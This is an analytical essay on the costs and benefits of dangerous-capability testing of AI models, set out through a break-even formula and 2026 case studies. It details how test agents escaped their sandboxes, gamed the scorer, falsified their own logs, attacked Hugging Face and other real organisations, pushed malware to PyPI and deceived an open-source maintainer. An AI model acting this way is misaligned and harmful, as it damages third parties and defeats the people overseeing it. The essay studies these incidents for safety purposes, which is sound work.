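METR's argument implies a lower value for H, the harm that a changed decision averts. In the earlier illustration, the test had a benefit of 50 and a cost of 10. If two-fifths of the possible harm comes from theft or internal use before the test, H falls from 1,000 to 600 and the benefit falls to 30. The test is still worth running, but it protects people less than it appears to.

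METR still described testing before release as probably necessary, and said it could prevent many harms by outside users. It wanted developers to also test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, to forecast what future models would be able to do, and to avoid building models that their protections could not handle. It also recommended measures such as stronger security, monitoring of internal use and protection for whistleblowers, which would help even if a test missed something.

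Shevlane and colleagues had proposed a similar timetable in 2023. Developers would test weaker models for early warning signs before a major training run, then test again at regular intervals during training. They could change their methods or pause in response to the results. They might also need to test before their own engineers used the model as a coding assistant.

Earlier testing has risks, because every test means running a model whose abilities are uncertain. OpenAI's July incident happened during testing before release. Suppose a developer tests a model at five stages instead of one, with a 5% chance of an accident each time. If the chances are independent, the chance of at least one accident rises from 5% to about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). The real increase would probably be smaller, because models are less capable early in training and the early results can guide the containment of later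 tests. Still, someone who accepts METR's argument about timing has to take the accident argument more seriously.

Developers can't test a model before training it, so they have to predict its abilities from weaker models when deciding whether to train it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called this a "fun guessing game". In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) explain why it is difficult. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which are lesser skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If they find none, they assume they can safely build a somewhat larger model.

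This can fail in two ways. The dangerous ability may follow its precursor so quickly that it appears before the next scheduled test, in which case more frequent testing would help. Or both may appear together, perhaps because one improvement produced them both, leaving no warning period. A breakthrough in elicitation could reveal both at once without any further training. METR's argument therefore supports testing earlier and adopting security measures before any test gives an alarming result.

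### A model that passes may still be dangerous

Tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability, so an inability argument must assume that the testers drew out every ability that matters. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that a safety case should state and justify such assumptions.

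Treating a test score as the limit of a model's ability can greatly underestimate the model. In a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws of one common type. A later project, Naptime, gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. The model then exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and 100% when it had several attempts.

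A model might also learn a missing skill from the material it encounters during a task, so even if it narrowly fails each component, it is risky to infer that it would fail the whole task. The model might also underperform deliberately. Testers can try to overcome this by fine-tuning it on examples of the skill, but this becomes difficult when the model is better at the skill than humans, because people then have no examples to give it. Testers may also not think of the right task.

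How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. To rule out misuse, testers need to be better than attackers at finding out what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers can probably outperform amateurs, especially if only the testers can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training. They may not outperform a well-funded state, and they lose much of their advantage if somebody steals the model. If an autonomous model has harmful goals of its own, testers need to be as good as the model itself at using its abilities, and the model could go well beyond anything they had found. According to The Conversation, testing agents one at a time will also miss dangers that arise in groups, such as collusion and errors that spread between agents.

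If tests find nothing dangerous, developers and governments may treat that as permission to proceed. Shevlane and colleagues listed "overtrust in evaluations" among the limits of their proposal. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) calls the common methods "fundamentally inadequate" and argues that they increase the risks from AI. Their weakness matters more because companies have made safety commitments that depend on them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and many such commitments take effect only when a model reaches a capability threshold. If a test misses the capability, the commitment does not take effect. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has concluded that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

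This argument concerns r, and it shows that the break-even rule is too generous. The rule assumes that a test which misses a dangerous ability merely does no good. If a clean result persuades a developer to drop a precaution that it would otherwise have taken, the test has made things worse. Let f be the chance of this happening when the ability is present, and assume for simplicity that the harm is again H. The rule then becomes

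q × (r − f) × H > a × L + C

With the earlier values of q = 0.1, r = 0.5 and H = 1,000, an f of 0.1 reduces the benefit from 50 to 40. A weaker test with r = 0.2 and f = 0.15 would have a benefit of only 5, half the cost of 10. If f is larger than r, the developer would do better not to test, even if testing were free and perfectly safe.

Defenders of testing can reply that a developer without test results doesn't necessarily become more careful, and may release the model anyway, relying on guesswork or its experience with the previous one. If a model fails a test by a wide margin, that is still useful evidence. A developer can also choose to strengthen safeguards when a test reveals a dangerous ability, but not relax them when it doesn't. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that evaluations "can indicate the latest point at which action must be taken".

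A developer can avoid false assurance by using test results only to add precautions, but this rule is hard to keep to because it prevents the developer from using tests to exempt harmless models from strict protection. If the developer can lift restrictions after a clean result, the danger of false assurance returns. The objection is therefore strongest against short tests that a company uses to justify fewer precautions, and weakest against tests that can only lead to more. It also matters less for hacking tests than it used to, because the leading models now complete many of the tasks that earlier ones failed.

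A model's successes on these tests also need interpretation. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that a dangerous-capability test should measure how a model changes a credible threat. Attackers already have some skills and resources of their own, so a model that completes a moderately difficult hacking task might add a great deal to what an amateur can do and almost nothing to what a government's hackers can do. Overlooking this would lead to restrictions that protect nobody, which is a harm of testing but a much smaller one than missing a real danger.

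### The comparison with gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists make a pathogen more dangerous, for example by helping it spread more easily, to study it. They hope to prepare for a natural threat, but the altered pathogen could escape or somebody could copy the method. Both critics and testers have applied the term to AI. In the dispute over the GPT-4 test, a member of ARC said his organisation had to handle the risk from "gain-of-function-like research" carefully.

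Shevlane and colleagues limited the comparison with gain-of-function research to a small part of testing. They distinguished fine-tuning an existing model with standard methods from work in which producing the dangerous ability would be a research achievement, perhaps good enough for an academic conference. They thought the comparison arguably fit the second kind of work, especially if the resulting model was highly capable and general-purpose. Such work might require very high security and a demanding risk assessment beforehand.

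The comparison holds well there, because the researchers would be creating a new danger. A reader who discussed ARC's work online described a dilemma for testers. If they develop very powerful methods for making models dangerous, a leak could do great harm, but if their methods are too weak, the test will give a false picture because an attacker may go much further. The reader also wanted testers to commit in advance to stopping once models became frightening enough, even if nobody else agreed.

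The comparison with gain-of-function research fits most capability tests less well. Virologists who give a virus a new trait make something that would not otherwise have existed, whereas testers who switch off a model's misuse filters only expose an ability it already had from training. In this respect, training the model is closer to gain-of-function research than testing it is. Testing is more like examining a pathogen already in circulation, which scientists generally regard as useful but do in a secure laboratory. METR similarly noted that researchers must take strong security measures with dangerous pathogens, and asked developers of powerful AI to do the same long before release.

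A test can do harm even when the model already has the dangerous ability. OpenAI's models were able to break into Hugging Face before July 2026, and the break-in happened because somebody ran them on a hacking task without the usual safeguards. Like a stored virus, a model can't do harm until somebody uses it. The comparison with a virus is therefore a good argument for handling models carefully, though it does little to show that testing creates dangerous abilities.

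Testing adds the least danger when a model is about to be released, as GPT-4 was, and the most when testers have trained a new model specifically to be dangerous. Testing a model that its developer is holding back falls somewhere in between. The model already has the ability, but a test with its safeguards off may be the most dangerous thing anyone does with it.

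## The OpenAI hacking test that reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face, OpenAI and a team of outside reviewers have each published an account of the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared the same day. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The accounts largely agree about the events, but OpenAI and the reviewers differ over what the agents were looking for.

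### The test and the two models

ExploitGym is a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks. In each task, the agent has to attack a piece of software through a specified flaw. OpenAI uses the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, and it ran this test with the models' refusals reduced and the misuse filters turned off.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox without a direct internet connection. It could install software through an internal package service, which fetched programs from outside and kept copies. Many agents shared this service. It became the weak point in the containment because it had a route to the internet and agents could see traces that others had left in it.

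The two models that took part were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public, and an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack and Sol for about 5%.

As far as the reviewers could tell, the research model was not built to demonstrate dangerous behaviour, and it was not a "helpful only" version trained not to refuse requests. The case therefore does not closely resemble gain-of-function research, although OpenAI withheld some details of the model's training and use.

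### Warnings from May to July

The first signs came from training runs rather than hacking tests. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it had no internet access. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried and failed to get out through the package service.

Four days later, another agent in training needed a protein database file it could not reach. It left a note in the package service asking any other agent to upload the file. More agents found such notes on 13 May and added their own, and the service gradually became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board.

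OpenAI's staff or monitoring systems noticed something wrong on four occasions:

| Date | What they noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response at the time |
| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
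| 5 July | After the package service crashed, evidence that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems | Began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert |

The alert of 27 June was the clearest missed opportunity. Responders found that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the day before. The run continued for another week, until the agents' heavy activity crashed the service.

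OpenAI's report does not explain the advice to carry on. One possible reason is that evidence of hacking looks less alarming when it comes from a hacking test. The responders may have seen agents doing roughly what the test required, but in the wrong place.

The repairs of 5 and 6 July closed the flaws that the agents had used, and the rebuild erased the message board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet realise that the board existed or understand why contact between agents mattered. The company had fixed the software without addressing the behaviour that had led agents to attack it. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the public internet, and by that afternoon they were exchanging messages through the rebuilt service.

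### The intrusion and its discovery

On 9 July, two agents separately gained control of the virtual machines that contained their sandboxes, and one then reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. The next day, an agent found exposed login credentials online for 14 Hugging Face users and shared them on the board.

Agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's production systems early on 11 July, and first ran their own commands there that afternoon. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, seen some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used someone's account on an unnamed storage service as a staging area, and broke into a customer's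 environment at Modal, a cloud computing company.

Hugging Face found no sign that the attackers had altered its public models or datasets. Its later technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. The timeline starts before the break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on other organisations' systems.

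Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then tried to analyse the records with commercial models. These refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers. Safeguards therefore hindered the victim's investigation, although the models that carried out the attack had been running with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards, and advised other organisations to have a suitable model ready in advance.

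The attack had already weakened when Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment, including all those the reviewers had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but do not know which. No account attributes the shutdown to a decision by OpenAI's staff to stop the attack, so luck may have helped limit the damage.

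In its first public statement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The technical report gives a less flattering account. After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The alert on 19 July was about agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems, where they gained administrator access and read 956 stored secrets. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in.

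According to OpenAI, the activity that triggered that alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore learned that it was responsible only because later agents had also attacked OpenAI, six days after the intrusion ended. If they had not, the source of the attack might have stayed unknown for longer.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that resulted from a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages between agents.

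ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). Agents that could do their tasks had little reason to look for help.

ExploitGym's creators estimate that an even larger share, about 30–40%, cannot be solved through the specified flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, so models have apparently solved about 70 or more tasks that should be unsolvable that way. Either the estimate is too high or some models reached the answer by a route the task did not allow. OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the hidden text was right, so its results do not show which route a model took. If some models did take a disallowed route, the test also credited them with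 skills they had not shown.

OpenAI let some agents use much more reasoning than its products allow, because it wanted to measure the most they could do. Some agents ran for days, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board.

The agents then shared each discovery with one another. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some coordinated other agents, and some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances of passing but that might help the rest. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to the package service.

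The reviewers disagree with OpenAI about the main purpose of the attack. In OpenAI's account, the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. (Both accounts infer motives largely from the reasoning that the models write out as they work.)

The strongest evidence for the reviewers' view is that the agents already had a way to get the answers. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they found a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. However, they had read the research paper describing the test and concluded that the scorer would examine their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They spent much of their later effort trying to get round this check, and hoped to find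 clues to it in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting what they already knew.

The accounts differ in emphasis. The reviewers had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect these classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

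Under both explanations the agents were reward hacking, but the useful precautions differ. If the agents were looking for solutions, testers should keep solutions out of reach. If they were targeting the scorer, hiding the solutions would not have helped much, and removing the impossible tasks would have been more useful.

The agents' instructions told them to use only the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, so ignorance of the rules does not explain the attack. One agent reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the activity malicious and took no part. The reviewers found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

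### How far the outside review can be trusted

The review is the only account by people who worked for neither company. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, though OpenAI gave them computing credits worth about $400,000. They could interview researchers and read the agents' unedited reasoning.

The reviewers' access improved as they asked for more. OpenAI first supplied about 80 records of agents' work and soon raised this to about 285. Checks showed that this larger set contained only around 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited the reviewers back and provided more records, bringing the total to about 1,300. The reviewers learned only on this second visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying entries in their own records. About 7% of the records contained false entries. These all appeared to be small experiments, but the reviewers could not rule out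 subtler ones.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July and seven agreed questions, leaving out the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues state that they marked every removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and say this influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by the findings.

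They also relied heavily on AI to read the records, many of which ran to millions of tokens. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. They saw no specific instance of it lying, but were not confident that they would have detected one.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The criticism is fair about the review's scope, because an accident investigator would normally want to examine the company's decisions, and the review could not assess why staff let the run continue on 27 June. But the reviewers had extensive evidence about the agents' behaviour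 between 8 and 13 July, and their disagreement with OpenAI about motive suggests that they reached their own conclusions.

### Did the test cause the harm?

A good deal of evidence suggests that the test conditions mattered. OpenAI says its product filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, and its later comparison of safeguard settings also supports this explanation. Wijk and colleagues did not test the filters but thought they would probably have blocked many of the actions.

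The reviewers also concluded that ExploitGym had contributed. Its impossible tasks pushed agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Because the tasks involved flaws in existing software, agents often thought of downloading other versions of that software, which led them to the package service. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to organise long projects. A smaller test of solvable tasks would have given agents less reason to look for a way out and fewer other agents to work with.

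Similar behaviour had already appeared in training, where OpenAI's own system had rewarded it, and this is the main evidence against blaming the test. In one example from OpenAI, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gained full control of its environment and used it to change the time.

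OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and found that this kind of cheating had increased during the training runs that led to the incident. In one run, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level in that run, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, became much more common.

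These findings come from OpenAI's own retrospective analysis. The reviewers could not check them because the origins of the behaviour in training were outside their remit, but they could examine whether ExploitGym had contributed, a question OpenAI had asked them to add. The independent evidence is therefore more informative about the test's contribution than about training's. Still, a developer has little to gain by inventing evidence that its training rewarded bad behaviour, and the dated events from May support the account.

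Agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts without authorisation before the July break-in, though on a far smaller scale. On 26 May, in what OpenAI describes as an unrelated research workload, they found exposed credentials for the site and used them to create a repository and a relay to the internet.

The evidence suggests that training gave the models a tendency to attack their surroundings when a task seemed impossible, and that the test encouraged it unusually strongly. Without hacking tests, OpenAI's models would still have had this tendency, and any long, frustrating task might have triggered it. The tendency also makes it doubtful that a stronger sandbox would be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. But none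 of the earlier episodes that OpenAI describes led to a break-in of this size, so the test conditions probably explain much of the scale.

Human decisions also contributed to the attack. It would not have happened if staff had stopped the run on 27 June and kept it stopped until they understood the agents' behaviour. By 5 July the company knew that agents in this test had taken control of a shared service. OpenAI then had evidence about the chance of an accident, *a* in the break-even rule, but it restarted the tests two days later with the same research model. A supporter of testing can reasonably regard this as bad management of a useful test, but then the case for testing depends on how well a company responds to alarms, and OpenAI responded badly to at least two.

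### A model that was never going to be released

The usual defence of safeguards-off testing, that a developer must know what a model can do before releasing it, does not fit the main model in this case. OpenAI described the model as a "pre-release model" on 21 July, but a week later said it was an internal research prototype that had never been intended for the public. OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face.

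The research model would not be released and would have no public users, so the test results could not inform the usual decisions about delaying a release or changing the filters for those users. In the break-even rule, this removes much of H, the harm that a changed decision averts, but the possible damage from an accident stays the same.

Some reasons for testing remain. METR argued in 2025 that models can be dangerous inside the company that built them, and a few OpenAI staff were using this one. A high score could have justified tighter security against theft or limits on internal use. It could also have helped OpenAI predict the abilities of later models. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate whether the research model would have contributed indirectly to public products, for instance by generating training data for them.

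These reasons support testing the model at some point, but they did not make it urgent. OpenAI had no release date approaching, so it could have postponed the test for several weeks to investigate the events of June and early July with little risk to public safety. It could not argue, as a company about to release a model can, that delaying a test may leave users exposed.

The test did reveal something important, since OpenAI withdrew the research model after discovering how it behaved. But this is a poor argument for running the test in this way. ExploitGym was supposed to measure hacking skill, and OpenAI learned about the model's conduct from an attack on another company. It could have learned much of the same from the warnings in May and June, without such an attack.

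### What one incident can establish

This single, well-documented case proves that agents in a hacking test can get past a leading developer's containment, cooperate in large numbers and break into a real company without anybody asking them to.

The incident cannot show how often such things happen, because OpenAI has not published how many comparable tests ended without one. The 700 attacking agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, and most of them had been on the same message board for hours before the attack began, so for estimating risk they are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

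The case is also weak evidence about which causes mattered most, because they all occurred together. The agents had reduced safeguards, impossible tasks, large budgets and a way to contact each other, and the main model had previously been rewarded for cheating. The records show which of these appeared in the agents' reasoning, but not whether the attack would have happened if one had been missing.

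The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The list makes it harder to dismiss the July attack as a freak event, as OpenAI's word "outlier" might suggest. But it doesn't show how often such incidents happen, because it doesn't count the occasions on which nothing went wrong.

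METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data. In this case they could do neither, because OpenAI had deactivated the research model after the incident and restricted access to it. With access, they could have given the model only solvable tasks, or a smaller budget, and seen whether it still tried to break out. That experiment would need much stronger containment than the original test, because the model is known to have broken out before.

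## Tests with an open internet connection, by mistake and by design

OpenAI's agents had to break out of a sandbox before they could attack Hugging Face. In the other incidents that came to light in the summer of 2026, the agents already had internet access. Several developers had wrongly believed that their test environments, all built by the contractor Irregular, were closed off from the internet, while AISI had allowed access on purpose.

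### The environments built by Irregular

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first public statement, Anthropic began searching its records of hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. It found the first suspicious records that day and halted all such tests. The search covered 141,006 runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model had broken into an outside organisation's systems in six of them. In four of those six runs, it was the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

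All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic wrongly told the models they had no internet access, and did not tell them which systems they were allowed to attack. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and reports that neither company knew about it before the review. Anthropic had meant to test with both the safeguards and the internet off. Instead, it tested with the internet on, the riskiest of the four versions described earlier, and without the live monitoring that might have revealed the mistake. The models still had their ordinary safety training, unlike "helpful only" versions.

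The models needed only basic methods to get in. At first, Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In August, while gathering records for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access that its earlier search had missed. In one of them, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass flagged 9.2 million records with signs of internet use, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The total is therefore seven runs, and the oldest incident went unnoticed for about seven months.

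Other developers had also used Irregular's environments. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Meta disclosed a break-in by one of its models during an Irregular test, and that OpenAI acknowledged something similar. An Irregular spokesperson told the BBC that Meta's case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. OpenAI's case at Irregular is separate from the Hugging Face attack, which The Record's Alexander Martin calls a genuine sandbox escape. METR also checked its own tests, and said in a security update at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

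### What the models concluded about their targets

The four Claude models reacted differently to signs that they had reached real systems.

| Model | Runs | What it concluded about the target | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | Used up its token budget, after trying eight times to abandon the task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company, but part of the exercise | Never stopped because the target was real |
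| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated | Ran out of time while preparing a further attack |
| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated at first, real in the end | Stopped by itself |

After failing to get into its intended target, a fictional company, Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name. It wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real. Anthropic's researchers later paused the transcript of one run at various points and questioned the model. It answered that the company was real 89% of the time, and that it had permission to be there 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had given permission, it answered every time that nobody had.

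Mythos 5 set out to plant malicious software on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, so that its fictional target would install it. Early on it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One company's system leaked login credentials, which the model used to get into that company's database.

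After its assigned target shut down on a timer, the internal research model spent a long time testing whether its surroundings were real. It decided it was inside a replica of the entire internet and attacked a neighbouring system. Much later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of bounds and stopped.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible. It tried the command for quitting, but the command did not work. Only about 1% of its recorded reasoning mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated third party.

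### Anthropic's change of mind

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the test, and alignment is how far a model behaves as its developers intend. The models had been given false information and had believed it, arguably reasonably. Anthropic added that its most recent model was the one that had stopped. This was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but Anthropic warned against concluding much from three cases.

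By 9 September Anthropic had largely abandoned the first of these judgements. It now found that the models had shown biased reasoning, reading evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue, and recklessness, continuing to pursue the task even when this could do harm. It also conceded that it should not have used the models' writing to make strong claims about what they believed.

The evidence for biased reasoning comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, without the earlier history. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them as real. For the internal research model the figures were 66% and 31%, although these cover only the period when it was investigating the question.

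In the second kind of experiment, researchers replayed the record up to some point, changed what the model had just seen or read, and let it continue. In one test, they gave Mythos 5 stronger evidence that the internet was real just before it committed to the PyPI plan. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Only a plain statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

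When the last thing Mythos 5 read was a reminder of which systems were in bounds, it stopped 90% of the time. This fell to 40% if the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. An instruction given only at the start of a run lasting many hours may therefore offer little protection.

Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made no difference to its behavior. A notice forbidding access lowered the share of replays in which it touched the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, clearer rules might have prevented the incident.

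The replays also weaken the encouraging comparison that Anthropic drew in July. When researchers restarted the internal research model at the point where it had stopped, it stopped again within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays, so its original restraint may have been luck. When the instructions allowed it to abandon a broken task without penalty, it did so every time, soon after finding that its target had gone. This result and the failed quit command in the January case suggest a simple precaution for long tests, which is to give the model a working way to quit without penalty.

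These experiments have limits. Other AI models graded many of the results, and a model restarted halfway through an attack may continue partly because its record already contains harmful steps. The comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute percentages, as Anthropic advises.

Anthropic then built simulated exercises in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did so in 21% and 22% of runs, although versions of both had attacked real organisations. Mythos 5 was an outlier, and its successors returned to roughly the earlier level. The exercises may exaggerate all these rates, because the automated tester tried to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also acted harmfully only when they had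 concluded, correctly, that everything was simulated.

Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour, but identified a decision that probably contributed. It had trained two versions of the model. The first version's training included deliberately impossible tasks, which rewarded it only for accepting failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on Anthropic's tests of conduct, though within the normal variation between training runs, and staff found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version, and now calls removing the impossible tasks a mistake.

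METR is conducting an outside review under an agreement with Anthropic that runs for an initial eight weeks. Reviewers have access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. This access is considerably broader than what OpenAI allowed, which was limited to seven agreed questions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its own research is separate from this review.

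### Irregular's explanation and its critics

Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, is mainly about the real company whose name matched a fictional one. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized firm reach sensitive data. Irregular usually checks that the names it invents do not belong to anyone, but it missed this one, which it attributes to human error. The instructions gave the models the addresses of the simulated target, and nearly all of them stayed there, but in a handful of runs they targeted the real website.

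Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. Ordinary security software does little to help find these incidents, because it flags intended attacks as well as unintended ones. Irregular also argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential, since real attackers use the internet.

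The critics The Record interviewed were unimpressed. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that Irregular treats all the disclosures as one issue arising from a single scenario, but also describes internet access as a problem in many incidents at several organisations. A shared cause, he said, does not make them a single incident. Anthropic's account supports him, since its first three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios, only one of which involved the matching name, and the January case came from another challenge.

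Woodward also noticed that the post gives three explanations for the name: human oversight, the real website not being widely known, and the risk that somebody registers a matching name after a test has been designed. Irregular's proposed remedy, rechecking names before each run, directly addresses only the last. The post has no total count of incidents and no dates for its promised improvements, so outsiders cannot check much of it. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec thought the company should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests.

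The Record reported that the post does not say whether anyone had told the affected third parties. This complaint seems to be wrong or out of date, because the version on Irregular's website says they were told, though it gives no names or dates.

Irregular also argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about skill, but it does not explain why the models chose to attack the website. Anthropic's replays suggest that their conduct depended a good deal on what they had read about permission.

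### The connection that AISI left open

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. It connected the agents to the internet because they needed to download tools and because a capable human attacker would have internet access. AISI describes such access as common practice in these tests. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

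In the 10 runs that went wrong, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one long effort. It tried to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. SC Media reports that an outsider named Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer, and that the agent then tried to discredit Demir from a second account. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considers this the clearest example it has seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour by an agent towards a real person without specific instructions to deceive.

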